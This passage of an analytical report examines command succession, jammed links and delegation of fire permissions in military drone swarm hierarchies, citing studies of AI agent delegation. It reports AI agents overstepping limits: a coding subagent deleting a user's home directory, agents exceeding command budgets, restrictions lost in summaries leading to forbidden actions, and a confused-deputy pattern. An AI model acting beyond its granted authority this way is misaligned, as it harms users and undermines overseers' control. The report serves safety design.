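Suppose a shell kills the colonel at the river. Her brigade has already arranged who replaces her, usually a deputy, so an army's method is closer to the ranking in MATE-BT than to the rule in a SoNS that the nearest robot takes over. Armies and robots differ more in what the successor inherits than in how the successor is chosen.

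| | Brigade | SoNS | MATE-BT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor | A deputy or the next in seniority | The nearest robot | The next robot in a preset ranking |
| Goals | The commander's intent, which subordinates already have | The same goals and map | The same mission plan |
| Information | What the deputy and the staff have learned so far | Current reports from the robots below | Current observations, used to check each phase again |
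| Permissions | Those of the post, including reserved decisions | Supervision of the robots below | Control of phases and assignment of work |
| Responsibility | The successor answers for decisions from then on | Does not pass to the robot | Does not pass to the robot |

A robot that takes over has an identical copy of its predecessor's goals, whereas the deputy may have misunderstood the colonel. But the copy also includes any mistakes in those goals. Lee and colleagues assume that the mission plan stays valid throughout, so a successor continues with it even if the reason for the mission has disappeared. The deputy could notice that the forces behind the river had already left and ask the division whether the brigade should still hold the bridges.

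Copies can also stop being identical. In *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms* (Zhu, Dorigo and Heinrich, 2025), the brain of a stuck SoNS requests new code from an outside language model, and the code then spreads from neighbour to neighbour until every robot is running it. This worked in 17 of 20 simulated trials with 34 robots, and in one demonstration with six real robots. In the three failures, the new code had removed the mechanism that let the brain detect stuck robots, and the swarm left some of them behind. If a brain failed while its new code was still spreading, its successor might be running a different program from the robots it supervised. The method also needs a connection to the language model, which jamming could cut.

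The human successor's clearest advantage is information. The deputy has probably been in the headquarters for days and may have heard why the colonel distrusted the reports from the southern bridge. The new brain of a SoNS can collect fresh sensor data within a few time steps, but it lacks anything the old brain had worked out but not passed on.

Armies choose successors by seniority partly because people differ in experience and judgment. Robots running the same software do not, so it is reasonable for the nearest one to take over if it has the necessary sensors. But identical robots also share the same faults. If a misleading sensor reading caused the lead robot to steer its group into a wall, its successor would probably do the same, whereas a human deputy who had just seen the commander's plan fail would have good reason to try something else.

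The colonel had reserved the decision to blow up the northern bridge, so it now belongs to her successor as brigade commander, and the captain at the bridge still can't make it alone. Neither robot design has an equivalent to this reserved decision, because the new leader can do everything the old one could. A military designer would have to specify whether a reserved permission belongs to the position, to a particular machine, or to a person whom the machines must contact.

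The division can ask a deputy who took command to explain what he did, but responsibility doesn't pass from one machine to another. The officer who sent the drones must still answer for what happened, although she may not know that the controller changed.

### Four responses to a cut link

Suppose jamming cuts off the group in the middle of the 60-kilometre coast from the fleet controller, but the group's own controller can still reach all eight drones. The designers could have given the group's controller any of four responses.

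| Response | What the group does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Lands or hovers where it is | The watch over 20 km, and perhaps the drones |
| Return | Flies back to base | The watch over 20 km |
| Continue the last task | Patrols its sector as before | New orders, and reports to the officer |
| Replan within the intent | Changes its tasks to serve the purpose of the order | Predictability |

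Stopping or returning makes sense if unsupervised drones could do more harm than good. Returning also brings the group back into contact, if the drones can navigate without GPS. But either response lets an enemy open a 20-kilometre gap in surveillance just by switching on a jammer.

If the group continues its last task, the longest gap stays at five minutes, within the six-minute limit, and the controller doesn't have to make any judgments. But the limit was meant to prevent a small boat from landing unseen, as the order required. The group could meet the limit and still fail at this, because with the link cut, a boat could land in full view of a drone without the officer finding out.

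A group controller that replanned to serve the mission's purpose might send one drone out of the jammed area with the warning, and the other seven could still keep within the six-minute limit. If the messenger had to fly ten kilometres to regain contact, the officer would get the warning ten minutes late instead of not at all. But the fleet controller sent this group only a sector, a time limit and a list of things to report. The group controller can't replan around a purpose it never received, so the fleet controller has to send the purpose before the link fails. For the same reason, the U.S. Army wants soldiers two echelons down to remember the commander's intent.

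Replanning also makes it harder for everyone else to plan. If the fleet controller assumes that the silent group has gone home, it will spread the other 16 drones over the whole coast. Each will cover 3.75 kilometres, with gaps of 7.5 minutes, even though the silent group may still be watching the middle. If the controller assumes that the group is still patrolling when it has gone home, 20 kilometres of shore will be unwatched without anyone realising. A fixed response avoids both mistakes, because the controller can work out what the group is doing without hearing from it. A crude rule that they share may therefore be better than letting the group make a cleverer decision that the controller doesn't know about.

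The best response also depends on where the break is. A single drone that loses its group controller can safely go home, because its seven neighbours can cover the gap. If the officer loses the fleet controller, the same rule would bring all 24 drones home and leave the coast unwatched. If the drones continue instead, every tier works without her, under the permissions she last gave. The Pentagon's orchestrator is supposed to be able to work this way.

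### When to let go and when to reconnect

Designers can make a robot move from one of these responses to another as time passes. In *Facultative Swarming*, Zhou and Hunt (2026) propose that robots follow a central planner while they can and coordinate locally when they can't. After an unexpected disconnection, a robot would first follow the planner's last instructions, because those fit its situation best. As the instructions became outdated, it would gradually shift to a default behaviour stored before the mission. On the coast, the group might patrol as ordered for an hour, then switch to a simpler watch over the most likely landing places.

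Someone or something also has to decide when central control resumes. If the planner was only overloaded, it can call the robots back itself. If it was out of reach, the robots have to judge from local signs, such as whether the radio channel has cleared, and agree among themselves to reconnect. If an enemy may have taken over the planner, they first need a reason to trust it again. Zhou and Hunt offer no solution to this problem. Delay is also a problem because the robots' estimates of their positions and tasks drift further from the planner's over time.

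An overloaded planner can manage the switch to local control, but a suddenly jammed one can't, because it can't release robots it can no longer reach. Zhou and Hunt claim that the planner always manages the switch, since it is still present when it hands over control, but their simulations covered only overload. They also took the planner's running times from earlier benchmarks instead of using moving robots. The switching rule worked smoothly in those simulations, but that is little evidence of how it would work if the link were cut.

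### What an enemy would change

The outages in Zhu and colleagues' simulations lasted at most 30 seconds. Jamming can last for hours, and a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour travels 500 metres in 30 seconds, so a fast swarm would have much more trouble finding its missing members.

The failures were also random, whereas an enemy's jammer or explosion would tend to hit drones that are close together. The robot nearest a failed brain would then be among the most likely to have failed too. The SoNS should survive this, because any robot that loses its parent can become a brain, but it might break into many small groups that cannot see each other.

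One advantage of this design on a battlefield is that the brain only needs to reach its neighbours, so it doesn't need a powerful transmitter. That should make it harder to find by its radio signals than the group heads in Lin and colleagues' swarm, which used their own long-range channel.

The recruitment rule looks more vulnerable. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, a robot compares its own quality with the number another robot sends. An enemy drone that could imitate these messages might send a very high number and recruit the swarm. Encryption would make this harder, though not if the enemy had captured a working drone.

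False information can do more harm than no information. In *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms*, Oğuz, Garone and colleagues (2025) studied robots that sometimes received wrong positions from the robots above them in the hierarchy. The robots set up backup routes to the leader in advance, compared the data arriving by each route, and switched routes when the data disagreed. In simulations with 200 robots and a low rate of faults, nearly all the robots kept formation, whereas an unprotected swarm fell apart within 25 seconds.

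The researchers then raised the chance of a fault from 10% to 35% per second for 20 seconds. The protected swarm lost about half its robots in that time and some more afterwards. By the end of the 100-second trial, only a little over 30 were certain to be holding formation. The faults were accidental errors, and Oğuz and colleagues assumed that the leader had none. An enemy would have good reason to corrupt the leader, and the leader's false data would then be identical whichever route it took.

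So far, the evidence from combat is mainly of the simplest response, which is to continue the last task. The drones in Operation Spiderweb did this when they lost their pilots' signal, each finishing an attack that a person had begun. There seems to be no public record of a group controller that lost its link in battle and replanned for the drones below it, or of one machine that took over command of a group from another.

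## What happens to limits and permissions as they are passed down?

A machine hierarchy can break an officer's limits even if every controller in it obeys the limits it received. Groups of drones can together fire more often than the officer allowed, a restriction can lose its meaning when software rewords it, and a drone can act on a permission the officer has cancelled. Each problem has remedies, but most make the drones less useful when they lose their radio link.

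### What an officer delegates

Delegated authority is a bundle of five things: a task, the resources for it, limits on how to carry it out, a time when the permission ends, and the right to delegate parts of it to others. Suppose the 24 drones on the 60-kilometre coast are armed, and the officer now orders them to stop small boats from landing. Her order might travel down like this, with every entry either the same as the one to its left or narrower:

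| | Officer to fleet controller | Fleet controller to each group | Group controller to a drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Stop small boats landing on 60 km of coast | The same on 20 km | The same on 2.5 km |
| Resources | 24 drones, six weapon releases | Eight drones, two releases | One drone, with one release for only two of the eight |
| Limits | Fire only on a boat that keeps coming after a warning; no fire within 2 km of the harbour | The same | The same |
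| Expiry | 6 a.m. | 4 a.m. | 3 a.m. |
| Further delegation | Two more steps | One more step | None |

The count in the last row follows *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for controlling delegation among AI agents. These agents are programs, usually built on language models, that carry out tasks by using other software. A count of zero means that no further delegation is allowed. The proposal also includes permissions that apply only under a stated condition and permissions that need approval from several parties.

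*DelegateGuard* (2026) uses a similar bundle for office software, made up of a purpose, kinds of data, operations, destinations for the results and a number of remaining steps. An agent can't pass on any part of the bundle once its own permission is inactive.

Permission to do something need not include permission to let others do it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, suggests separate "meta-permissions" for delegating, because an agent may be good at a task but bad at judging who else can do it. For example, a group controller might be able to tell a boat from driftwood but not know which of its drones has a faulty camera.

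### Nobody can pass on more than they hold

The basic rule of delegation is that nobody can pass on more authority than they hold. If the officer isn't allowed to fire into the harbour, she can't authorise the fleet controller to do so, and the fleet controller can't authorise a drone to do so.

The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, applies this rule to subagents, who get no powers that the agent appointing them lacked. It is also stricter, since an agent generally may not delegate at all without the consent of the person he works for. The old maxim is *delegatus non potest delegare*, a delegate cannot delegate. But the law can hold a person to a deal that her agent had no authority to make, if she led the other side to believe he had it.

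Machines can also act on authority that only seems to exist. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government report, describes an agent that lacks a permission and asks another agent, which has it, to act instead. The second agent treats the request as legitimate and complies. Computer scientists call this second agent a confused deputy. A drone would also be a confused deputy if it fired whenever its group controller told it to, without checking what the controller had authority to order.

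Computer security has long enforced the narrowing rule with tokens, pieces of data that a program must present before it can use a resource. Anyone who holds a macaroon, a kind of token that Birgisson and colleagues described in 2014, can add restrictions to it but can't remove any. If P₁ is the set of things the first machine may do, P₂ the set for the second and so on, the rule requires that P₂ ⊆ P₁ and P₃ ⊆ P₂. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) concludes that the last AI agent in a chain of any length may do nothing that the first could not. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) applies the reverse rule to lists of forbidden combinations of actions, which each level can only add to.

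In *AgentCap* (2026), the software treats a request for wider authority as malformed. It also checks every signature and restriction from the agent at the bottom of the chain back to the original grant.

Few systems apply the rule to AI agents so far. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes narrowing permissions at each step as an intuition behind a few early proposals, not a settled consensus. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) found no widely deployed system that fully handles delegation between autonomous agents.

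*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an accident in July 2026. A user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent that had access to all the files, although the request covered only one folder.

### How six releases become twelve

The narrowing rule compares each permission only with the one directly above it. If the officer allows the fleet controller to fire six times, and the controller allows each of its three groups to fire four times, each group is within the officer's limit, but together they can fire twelve times.

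Giving each group a fixed share of two releases solves this, because the total stays at six even if the groups lose all contact with one another. Armies already divide scarce ammunition among units this way.

The drawback of fixed shares is that boats don't arrive evenly across the sectors. Suppose six boats come, each needs one release, and each is equally likely to be in any of the three sectors. Shares of two are enough only if exactly two boats come to each sector, which happens about 12% of the time. On average, 1.3 of the six boats would face a group that had used up its share while another group still had releases left. If only three boats come, the shares fall short only when all three come to the same sector, which happens one time in nine. So fixed shares work well if the officer allows more releases than she expects to need, but that also gives the machines permission to fire more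 often.

A shared counter avoids the mismatch. Any group may use any of the six releases, but it must check the counter first, which requires a working link. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that no design can avoid this requirement. Suppose one release is left and jamming separates two groups. Neither can tell whether the other has used it, so if each may fire without checking, both could fire and exceed the limit. A group that has lost contact can therefore safely use only the releases it received beforehand. A sensible compromise might be to give each group one release and keep three in the counter.

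The counter must also be able to block actions that exceed the limit. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, reports a test in which three AI agents, a planner, an executor and a verifier, were allowed 20 commands between them. They exceeded the limit in all five runs. When they could see a live count, they still exceeded it in four of five. When the software kept the count and blocked the 21st command, they stayed within the limit every time. Five runs are few, and the last result was almost guaranteed by the design. The more useful finding is that showing the agents the count helped so little. A fleet controller that only told its groups how many releases they had used might do no better.

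Even a counter that refuses requests over the limit can go wrong if a message gets lost. Zhu and Wang give an example with payments that applies equally to weapons. Suppose two groups have one release each, and the northern group uses its own. The southern group orders a drone to fire, but no confirmation comes back. After a while the fleet controller assumes the drone is dead and returns its release to the pool, and the northern group takes it and fires again. Then the southern drone, which had only lost contact, fires as ordered, bringing the total to three shots when only two were permitted.

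Zhu and Wang's remedy is to count an uncertain release as used until there is proof that it didn't happen. On the coast, this would mean losing a release for the night whenever a drone crashed without reporting.

Simple programming errors can undo these limits. *Concordat* (2026), a system for AI agents, deducts what a subordinate receives from its superior's budget, but version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts. A fleet controller with the same error could raise its own allowance from six releases to ten by giving a group minus four. The developers fixed the error in the next version.

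Permissions can also be dangerous in combination even when they don't exceed a total limit. Suppose one group is allowed to jam radios and another is allowed to warn boats by radio. Both follow their orders, but the crews never hear the warning, so they keep coming and the drones may fire on them. Muruaga's software handles such cases by checking each action, together with everything the agents have already done, against a list of forbidden combinations. It blocked all 544 simulated attempts to steal data by combining permitted actions. When he left one pair off the list, about 40% of the attempts succeeded, so somebody has to think of each dangerous combination in advance. The software also has to approve actions one at a time, so every group on the coast would need a link to it.

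### How a restriction loses its meaning

The officer's order was to fire only on a boat that keeps coming after a warning. The fleet controller might pass this on as "warn boats, then engage", and a group controller might shorten that to "engage warned boats". The order still includes the warning, but it now allows firing on a boat that has turned back. Software that compares permissions will miss the change unless the restriction is in a form it can compare, such as a distance or a number.

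Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested this kind of loss with office tasks. One language model correctly noticed that an action lacked a required approval, another wrote a handover note, and a third decided what to do. When the finding went into the note unchanged, the note always treated the missing approval as a reason to stop. After several rounds of compression, 97.2% of notes no longer did, and the last model chose a forbidden action 31.9% of the time. The researchers designed these rounds to put the restriction under pressure, so 97.2% is not a normal error rate. But even after a light summary, a quarter of notes no longer treated the missing approval as a reason to stop.

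In a related test, the last model chose a forbidden action 81.2% of the time. Adding a label telling it to stop reduced this to zero, while adding only the missing condition reduced it to 73.4%. For a drone, a "do not fire unless" field may matter more than a good explanation of the reason for the limit.

Small losses add up across a hierarchy. Suppose each translation preserves the restriction 98% of the time, with independent errors. An order is translated three times before it reaches any one drone, first from the officer's words into the fleet controller's plan, then into a group's orders, then into the drone's task. The chance that the restriction arrives intact is 0.98³, or about 94%. If the controllers word every order separately, reaching all 24 drones takes 1 + 3 + 24 = 28 translations. The chance that every drone gets the restriction is then 0.98²⁸, or about 57%, so at least one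 drone would be missing it on more than four nights in ten.

The tiers probably don't make errors independently, though, if they all use the same language model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from three companies on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, research on more than 350 models found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Neither result is about orders, but copies of one model should share even more errors.

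If every copy misread the same 2% of orders, the chance of the restriction reaching all 24 drones would rise from 57% to 98%. But shared errors are harmful when designers rely on one tier to catch another's mistakes. A checker that missed 2% of mistakes, independently of the translator, would reduce translation failures from one in 50 to one in 2,500, while a copy that shared the translator's errors would catch none of them.

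The steps also don't seem equally risky. If each of three steps carried a 2% risk of losing a restriction, about a third of the losses would happen at the first. Xu and colleagues gave AI agents 600 office tasks, such as preparing a batch of payments, in which the user had reserved certain actions, such as issuing the payments. More than 70% of the losses happened at the first step, when the lead agent restated the task. If the same holds for drones, the fleet controller's reading of the officer's own words needs checking most, and the officer is the best person to check it.

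Adding supervisors still made violations more common in their experiment. Agents took unauthorised actions in 2.7% of tasks with one level of supervisors and 19.8% with three, compared with 0.4% for an agent working alone. Yet the deeper hierarchies didn't lose the restriction more consistently, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the extra levels mostly gave agents more opportunities to act after it had been lost. The deeper hierarchies also had more agents and more handovers, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of depth. Hierarchies did complete more tasks, at 97% compared with about 86% for agents working alone or as equals.

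In one of their comparisons, unauthorised actions occurred in 1% of tasks when a strong model led workers of the same kind. With cheaper, weaker workers, the figure rose to 24.9%, although the leader lost the restriction about as often in both cases. A drone hierarchy would probably also have a strong leader and weaker workers, because a small drone can't carry as much computing power as a truck.

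Other kinds of loss do build up with each step. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had models translate texts repeatedly between languages and found that longer chains of translation generally distorted the texts more.

Reports going up to the officer can lose their qualifications too. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) tested whether restrictions on the use of information, including notes that a fact was unconfirmed, survived a handover. According to *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), summaries in that test kept the facts but dropped the restrictions. If "probably smugglers, not confirmed" reached the officer as "smugglers", she might permit something she would otherwise have refused.

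### Permissions that outlive their cancellation

Suppose the officer learns at 2 a.m. that refugees are crossing and cancels the permission to fire. Two groups get the message within seconds, but the middle group doesn't, because someone is jamming its link to the fleet controller. Its drones have permission until 3 a.m., and their group controller, whose own permission lasts until 4, can extend theirs by an hour. The drones could therefore still fire on the refugees for two hours after the officer cancelled the permission.

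Software agents have the same problem when someone stops a supervisor and its subordinates keep running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that a supervisor pass any shutdown to the agents below it, and that every agent run for only a limited time in case the message doesn't arrive. A jammer blocks the shutdown message, so the middle group would depend on the time limit.

The officer may only want to suspend the permission until she knows more. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) allows for this by distinguishing the authority an agent has received from the part it may currently use. The drones could keep their orders but hold fire, and no one would have to issue new permissions afterwards.

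Cancelling a controller's authority is harder than cancelling an order. In *AgentCap*, a permission is valid only if every step above it is still valid, so cancelling the authority of a group controller captured by the enemy also cancels every permission it passed on. This protects the group's eight drones from false orders, but they can't fire until a successor receives a new grant. A robot that automatically replaces a lost leader, as in a SoNS, would take over the group but would not have that grant.

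Some actions also cannot be stopped once they have started. Zhu and Wang note that when a permission expires, this does not undo an action already under way. An unguided bomb will still land if the officer cancels just after a drone drops it.

### The price of expiry, checks and built-in limits

Shorter permissions limit how long a drone can act on a cancelled order, but they also make it easier to disarm by jamming, so no duration avoids both problems. If a permission to fire lasts ten minutes and the fleet controller renews it every five, a drone that loses contact can fire for another five to ten minutes. An enemy can then disarm every drone on a coast by jamming it for ten minutes. A two-hour permission would outlast that jamming, but a drone that loses contact may then act on a cancelled order for almost two hours.

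A drone's orders and permissions can expire at different times, so losing contact need not end its whole mission. Permission to fire could end after ten minutes without contact, while the order to patrol lasted until morning. Jammed drones would then lose permission to fire but keep patrolling. Expiry requires a reliable clock in each drone, and it doesn't prevent the drones from collectively exceeding a total limit or instructions from losing their meaning as they are passed down.

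Checking a permission at the moment of use gives better protection. *AgentCap* checks for cancellations afresh at every step. However, a drone with no link to whoever records the cancellations can't do this and has to hold fire. Muruaga's software likewise does not act when it can't verify an agent's authority. In his tests, all the checks together reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed by 8.6 percentage points if a person could approve sensitive actions, and by 13.9 points if not.

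What the software checks against also matters. Xu and colleagues compared each action either with the user's original request or with a permission that the agents narrowed as they passed it down. The first method greatly reduced unauthorised actions and lowered task completion by only 1.6 points on average. The second eliminated unauthorised actions but lowered task completion by up to 36.3 points, because agents narrowed permissions too far and left the ones below unable to do necessary work. On the coast, a group controller might let each drone fire only within its own 2.5-kilometre stretch. A boat that drifted across the boundary after a warning could then escape both drones.

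Each drone could carry a copy of the officer's original order and check its task against it, even under jamming. Chen and colleagues tested something similar with office tasks. Their software attached the user's exact words to each requirement, along with a rule that a program could check, and signed the result so that nobody could alter it unnoticed. For one language model, this reduced violations under attack from 69.4% to 9.0%.

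But a signature also protects any mistake already in the order. When an attacker added a single line before the signing, violations rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with one model and from 16.7% to 97.2% with another. A stricter check before signing blocked these attacks, but it also refused between 11% and 46% of harmless requests, depending on the model. The check also had an unfair advantage because the researchers had based its word lists on the same attacks. Signing doesn't help with cancellations either, because the signed copy stays the same after the officer changes her mind.

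Limits fixed in the drone itself don't depend on any controller. The officer could enforce her limit of six releases by loading only six weapons, and no software error could then produce a seventh. The drones could also be programmed not to fire within two kilometres of the harbour. But nobody could lift that limit after take-off if the enemy landed in the harbour, and a drone that lost GPS might miscalculate the distance. These limits work best when they are physical or numerical. Building in the condition "keeps coming after a warning" would require software that can recognise when a boat has heard a warning and ignored it.

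### What armed forces already use

Armed forces have long put time limits, checks and built-in restrictions on individual weapons. The Hague Convention VIII of 1907 bans free-floating contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. A 1996 protocol on mines requires anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to self-destruct, with at least 90% doing so within 30 days. During the Cold War, U.S. bombers on alert would fly to a set point and turn back unless they received a coded order to continue. Many U.S. nuclear weapons also have permissive action links, which are built-in locks that open only with a code from higher authority.

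In all these cases, people give permission to a crew or a single weapon, and no machine passes part of that permission to another machine. Shared counters, signed orders and cancellation checks at every tier seem to be only proposals for drone hierarchies. The experiments behind them mostly used AI agents doing office work.

The Pentagon's orchestrator may be the first military system to need rules for passing limits and permissions down through tiers of machines. The Defense Innovation Unit's announcement of the orchestrator contest doesn't specify how lower tiers should enforce an operator's constraints, who keeps count across groups, or how a cancellation reaches a group that has lost its link.

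## Does stacking tiers remove human commanders from the middle?

So far, machine controllers have mostly filled positions that no officer ever held. No armed force has publicly cut an officer's post because software took over the work. The boldest claims about replacing people come from official plans and manufacturers' forecasts, while tests with published numbers are much more modest.

"Removing commanders" can mean three things. An army can abolish an existing post, so that a captain who leaves isn't replaced. It can avoid creating the post, by buying a thousand drones and letting software direct the groups from the start. Or it can keep the post but leave the holder only to confirm what software proposes. The hierarchy with 110 machine controllers between one person and 1,000 drones could involve any of the three, so it doesn't mean that 110 officers lost their jobs.

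### What officers in the middle do

The captain at the northern bridge has at least seven jobs. She interprets the battalion's order, allocates platoons and ammunition, coordinates the platoons, reports to the battalion, questions orders that no longer make sense, trains her soldiers and disciplines them.

Only some of a platoon leader's work happens in battle. The Department of the Army's *Rifle Company, Infantry Regiment* (1949, amended 1950) made him responsible for the platoon's "training, discipline, control, and tactical employment" and had him recommend to the company commander how to use it. A handbook for platoon leaders from the Center for Army Lessons Learned adds counselling, equipment, property and unit cohesion.

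| Job | What the captain does | Who does it for a group of drones |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret | Works out what holding the bridge requires | Software, or an operator who picks a tactic |
| Allocate | Gives each platoon a position and ammunition | Software |
| Coordinate | Keeps the platoons out of each other's line of fire | Software |
| Report | Tells the battalion what is happening | Software |
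| Question | Asks whether the order still serves its purpose | Software checks only whether the order is feasible |
| Train | Drills her soldiers | Engineers and soldiers, mostly before the mission |
| Discipline | Punishes a sentry who fell asleep | Nobody; a technician repairs or withdraws a faulty drone |

Software can therefore take over most of the captain's work during a battle but very little of her work between battles. The evidence is strongest for allocation and coordination, which several research teams have demonstrated on real robots, and weakest for interpretation, because the Pentagon has not published the orchestrator's results.

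The Army's usual argument for leaving decisions to people in the middle supports giving that level some freedom to decide, but it doesn't settle whether people must fill it. Older Army doctrine, excerpted in The Lightning Press' *ADRP 6-0 Mission Command (2012)*, holds that subordinate leaders often understand a battle better than their superiors do. Similar reasoning applies to a machine group controller, which receives data about its own sector before the fleet controller does.

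Every captain has to train her own company, but once soldiers have trained a recognition program, engineers can copy it to every drone of the same type. If an army fills its middle level with software, people still have to do the captain's training job, but ten groups of drones may need hardly more trainers than one.

Middle-level posts also prepare officers for higher ones. The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-22 Army Leadership and the Profession* (2019) makes developing subordinates part of every leader's work, and a colonel who commands a brigade has normally commanded smaller units first. An army with few junior commands would have to find another way to teach future colonels how plans fare against an enemy.

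### One operator for a whole fleet

The orchestrator is the clearest official attempt to reduce the number of people involved. The Pentagon wants one operator to direct a mixed fleet, and according to Newsroom America it wants to use cheap "consumable" drones in large numbers. ExecutiveGov reports that the best entries could lead directly to contracts for large-scale use, so any effect on staffing might come quickly if the software works.

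But the software would mainly replace pilots. Its goal, according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*, is to overcome the current limit of one drone per operator. If one operator took over ten drones from ten pilots, the Pentagon would need nine fewer pilots. Whether it would also need fewer officers depends on how many had commanded those pilots.

The contest's organisers also promised to preserve human oversight, according to *DIU, DAWG & Navy Launch $100M Prize Challenge for Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator* (Jamison, 2026). One person watching the whole fleet would satisfy that promise, so it does not guarantee human commanders at the levels between that person and the drones.

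The defence company L3Harris makes the most ambitious claim, for software called AMORPHOUS (Autonomous Multi-domain Operations Resiliency Platform for Heterogeneous Unmanned Swarms). The Defense Innovation Unit chose L3Harris to build a prototype that could operate "hundreds – or even thousands" of autonomous vehicles at once. The company was to supply the user interface, develop the software that lets the vehicles cooperate, and integrate the system. Its announcement describes what the prototype should do but gives no test results.

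Munoz, in *L3Harris' AMORPHOUS software targets drone swarm C2 capability*, reports that programme officials expect the software to let a single operator control thousands of systems. But Jon Rambeau, the L3Harris executive he interviewed, described the goal as control by "a very small number of operators". A single operator would not need a coordinator, but five operators sharing 5,000 drones probably would, and that coordinator would be a human commander in the middle.

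AMORPHOUS also doesn't stack tiers in the way Rambeau describes. A person sends a command to the swarm, and its members work out among themselves how to carry it out and how to fill the gap if one drops out. This is closer to Scharre's consensus structure than to his hierarchy. If it worked with thousands of drones, an army could do without both officers and machine controllers in the middle.

### How many drones one person has directed

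| System | Drones or robots | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AMORPHOUS | Thousands | The maker's expectation |
| Orchestrator | No number published | An official aim; live tests without published results |
| Atlas | Up to 96 | Chinese state media |
| RISE | 174 | A field test reported by its builders |
| British, Australian and U.S. trials | Up to 6 per launch | An Australian government account |
| Auterion | 3 | The maker's demonstration with live warheads |
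| Mayhem 10 | "Several" | The makers' demonstration |

RISE provides the best evidence that large numbers of machines need no human middle level. It used 174 robots, about the number of soldiers in a large company, which a captain would direct through at least four lieutenants, each with squad leaders below him. The RISE operator directed the robots without any intermediate commanders. But the robots carried out prepared tactics in a mock battle, and the fleet needed a team of engineers to keep it running.

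The armed demonstrations were much smaller. Soha's *Một người Mỹ điều khiển 3 UAV tấn công cùng lúc* relays Auterion's account of a test at Camp Blanding in Florida, in which one operator used three drones to destroy three separate targets. The operator authorised the attack and, as at Swarm Forge, designated the targets and left the details to the software. Auterion's chief executive concluded that using one pilot per drone is obsolete. The test supports that for three drones, but it doesn't show that a commander is unnecessary, because three pilots probably wouldn't have needed their own officer.

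Two other American companies, AeroVironment and Applied Intuition, demonstrated a small swarm of Mayhem 10 attack drones, which have a range of more than 100 kilometres. According to GSMinfo's *Один оператор — целый рой*, the drones divided tasks among themselves and reacted to new threats while a person watched. The companies did not say how many drones one operator can control. An impressive number would have been good publicity, so they probably didn't have one yet.

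The forecast of thousands of drones could still be right, even though a soldier controlled six, because RISE worked with far more than six robots in 2021. But large tests so far have used unarmed robots run by their developers, and the tests closest to ordinary military use or real weapons have involved a handful of drones.

### The trials on Salisbury Plain

In June 2026, British, Australian and U.S. soldiers tested drone swarms together for three weeks on Salisbury Plain in England under AUKUS, their countries' security partnership. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026), each operator received an area and a type of mission, then launched up to six drones, compared with two in earlier exercises. The software divided the area among the drones, which scanned it and sent pictures back to the operator's device. Soldiers repeatedly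 checked the recognition software's identifications, and these checks improved its performance in dense woodland.

So the software allocated and coordinated, while people chose the areas, judged the pictures and trained the software. A drone pilot from the Irish Guards called feeding images to it "a mammoth task", according to the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026). An Australian government scientist added that the three countries could retrain the software in the field and exchange the improved versions, whereas a captain can't copy a well-trained company.

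The British Army says that people must remain responsible for what happens even when robots make decisions and communicate with one another. It compares a swarm to a soldier who needs clear rules about what he may do before he acts, and says that getting three countries to agree on those rules was a key part of the experiment.

This is reasonable evidence that the three armies want people to stay in control, but weaker evidence that commanders in the middle of the hierarchy will do so, because headquarters can write the rules months beforehand and a swarm can then follow them without involving a captain. The armies did not publish how often soldiers rejected what the software identified, or how long they took to decide.

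The experiment also had hardly any middle tier of command to remove. The British swarm sent its data to a British server, which shared it with the American and Australian servers. The three countries took turns flying missions, and neither account mentions a fleet controller that gave tasks to all their swarms. Next year's experiment may be more informative, because the organisers plan to combine real and virtual drones into a swarm as large as an army might use in combat. One person can look at every picture from six drones, but with several hundred the organisers will have to decide whether to add people or let software choose which pictures anyone sees.

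### The rank of the person who gives the order

One of the Australian operators, Lance Corporal Kai Smith, was second in command of his section. A soldier that junior still has a platoon leader, a company commander and the rest of the chain of command above him. If he gives the order to the swarm, all the machine tiers are below the human hierarchy, and adding more tiers doesn't remove any officer's post.

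If the colonel instead spoke directly to the fleet controller, the software would divide her order among the groups, and her battalion and company commanders would have no part in it. The same program could therefore keep those commanders in the chain of command or bypass them, depending on who gives it orders.

The orchestrator's user could be an ordinary service member or a commander, because some descriptions refer to an operator and others to a commander. In ExecutiveGov's summary of the January announcement, Lieutenant General Donovan refers to commanders. In the November announcement, Max Strasiser, a senior official in the Pentagon's drone programme, spoke of putting "the operator at the center of autonomous operations" and of expanding commanders' options.

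An army that keeps its soldiers would probably end up with something in between. Suppose the colonel at the river has three battalions and a fleet of drones that she directs herself. Her captain at the northern bridge still commands, trains and disciplines a company, but no longer decides where the drones above the bridge look. The colonel would have taken away part of the captain's job without abolishing the post. An organisation chart would not reveal this, because it would show the drones reporting to the colonel whether or not the captain used to direct them.

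In the public tests so far, no senior commander has bypassed her subordinates this way. The operators have been soldiers with a few drones of their own, or people working with the developers.

### A Russian system that waits for confirmation

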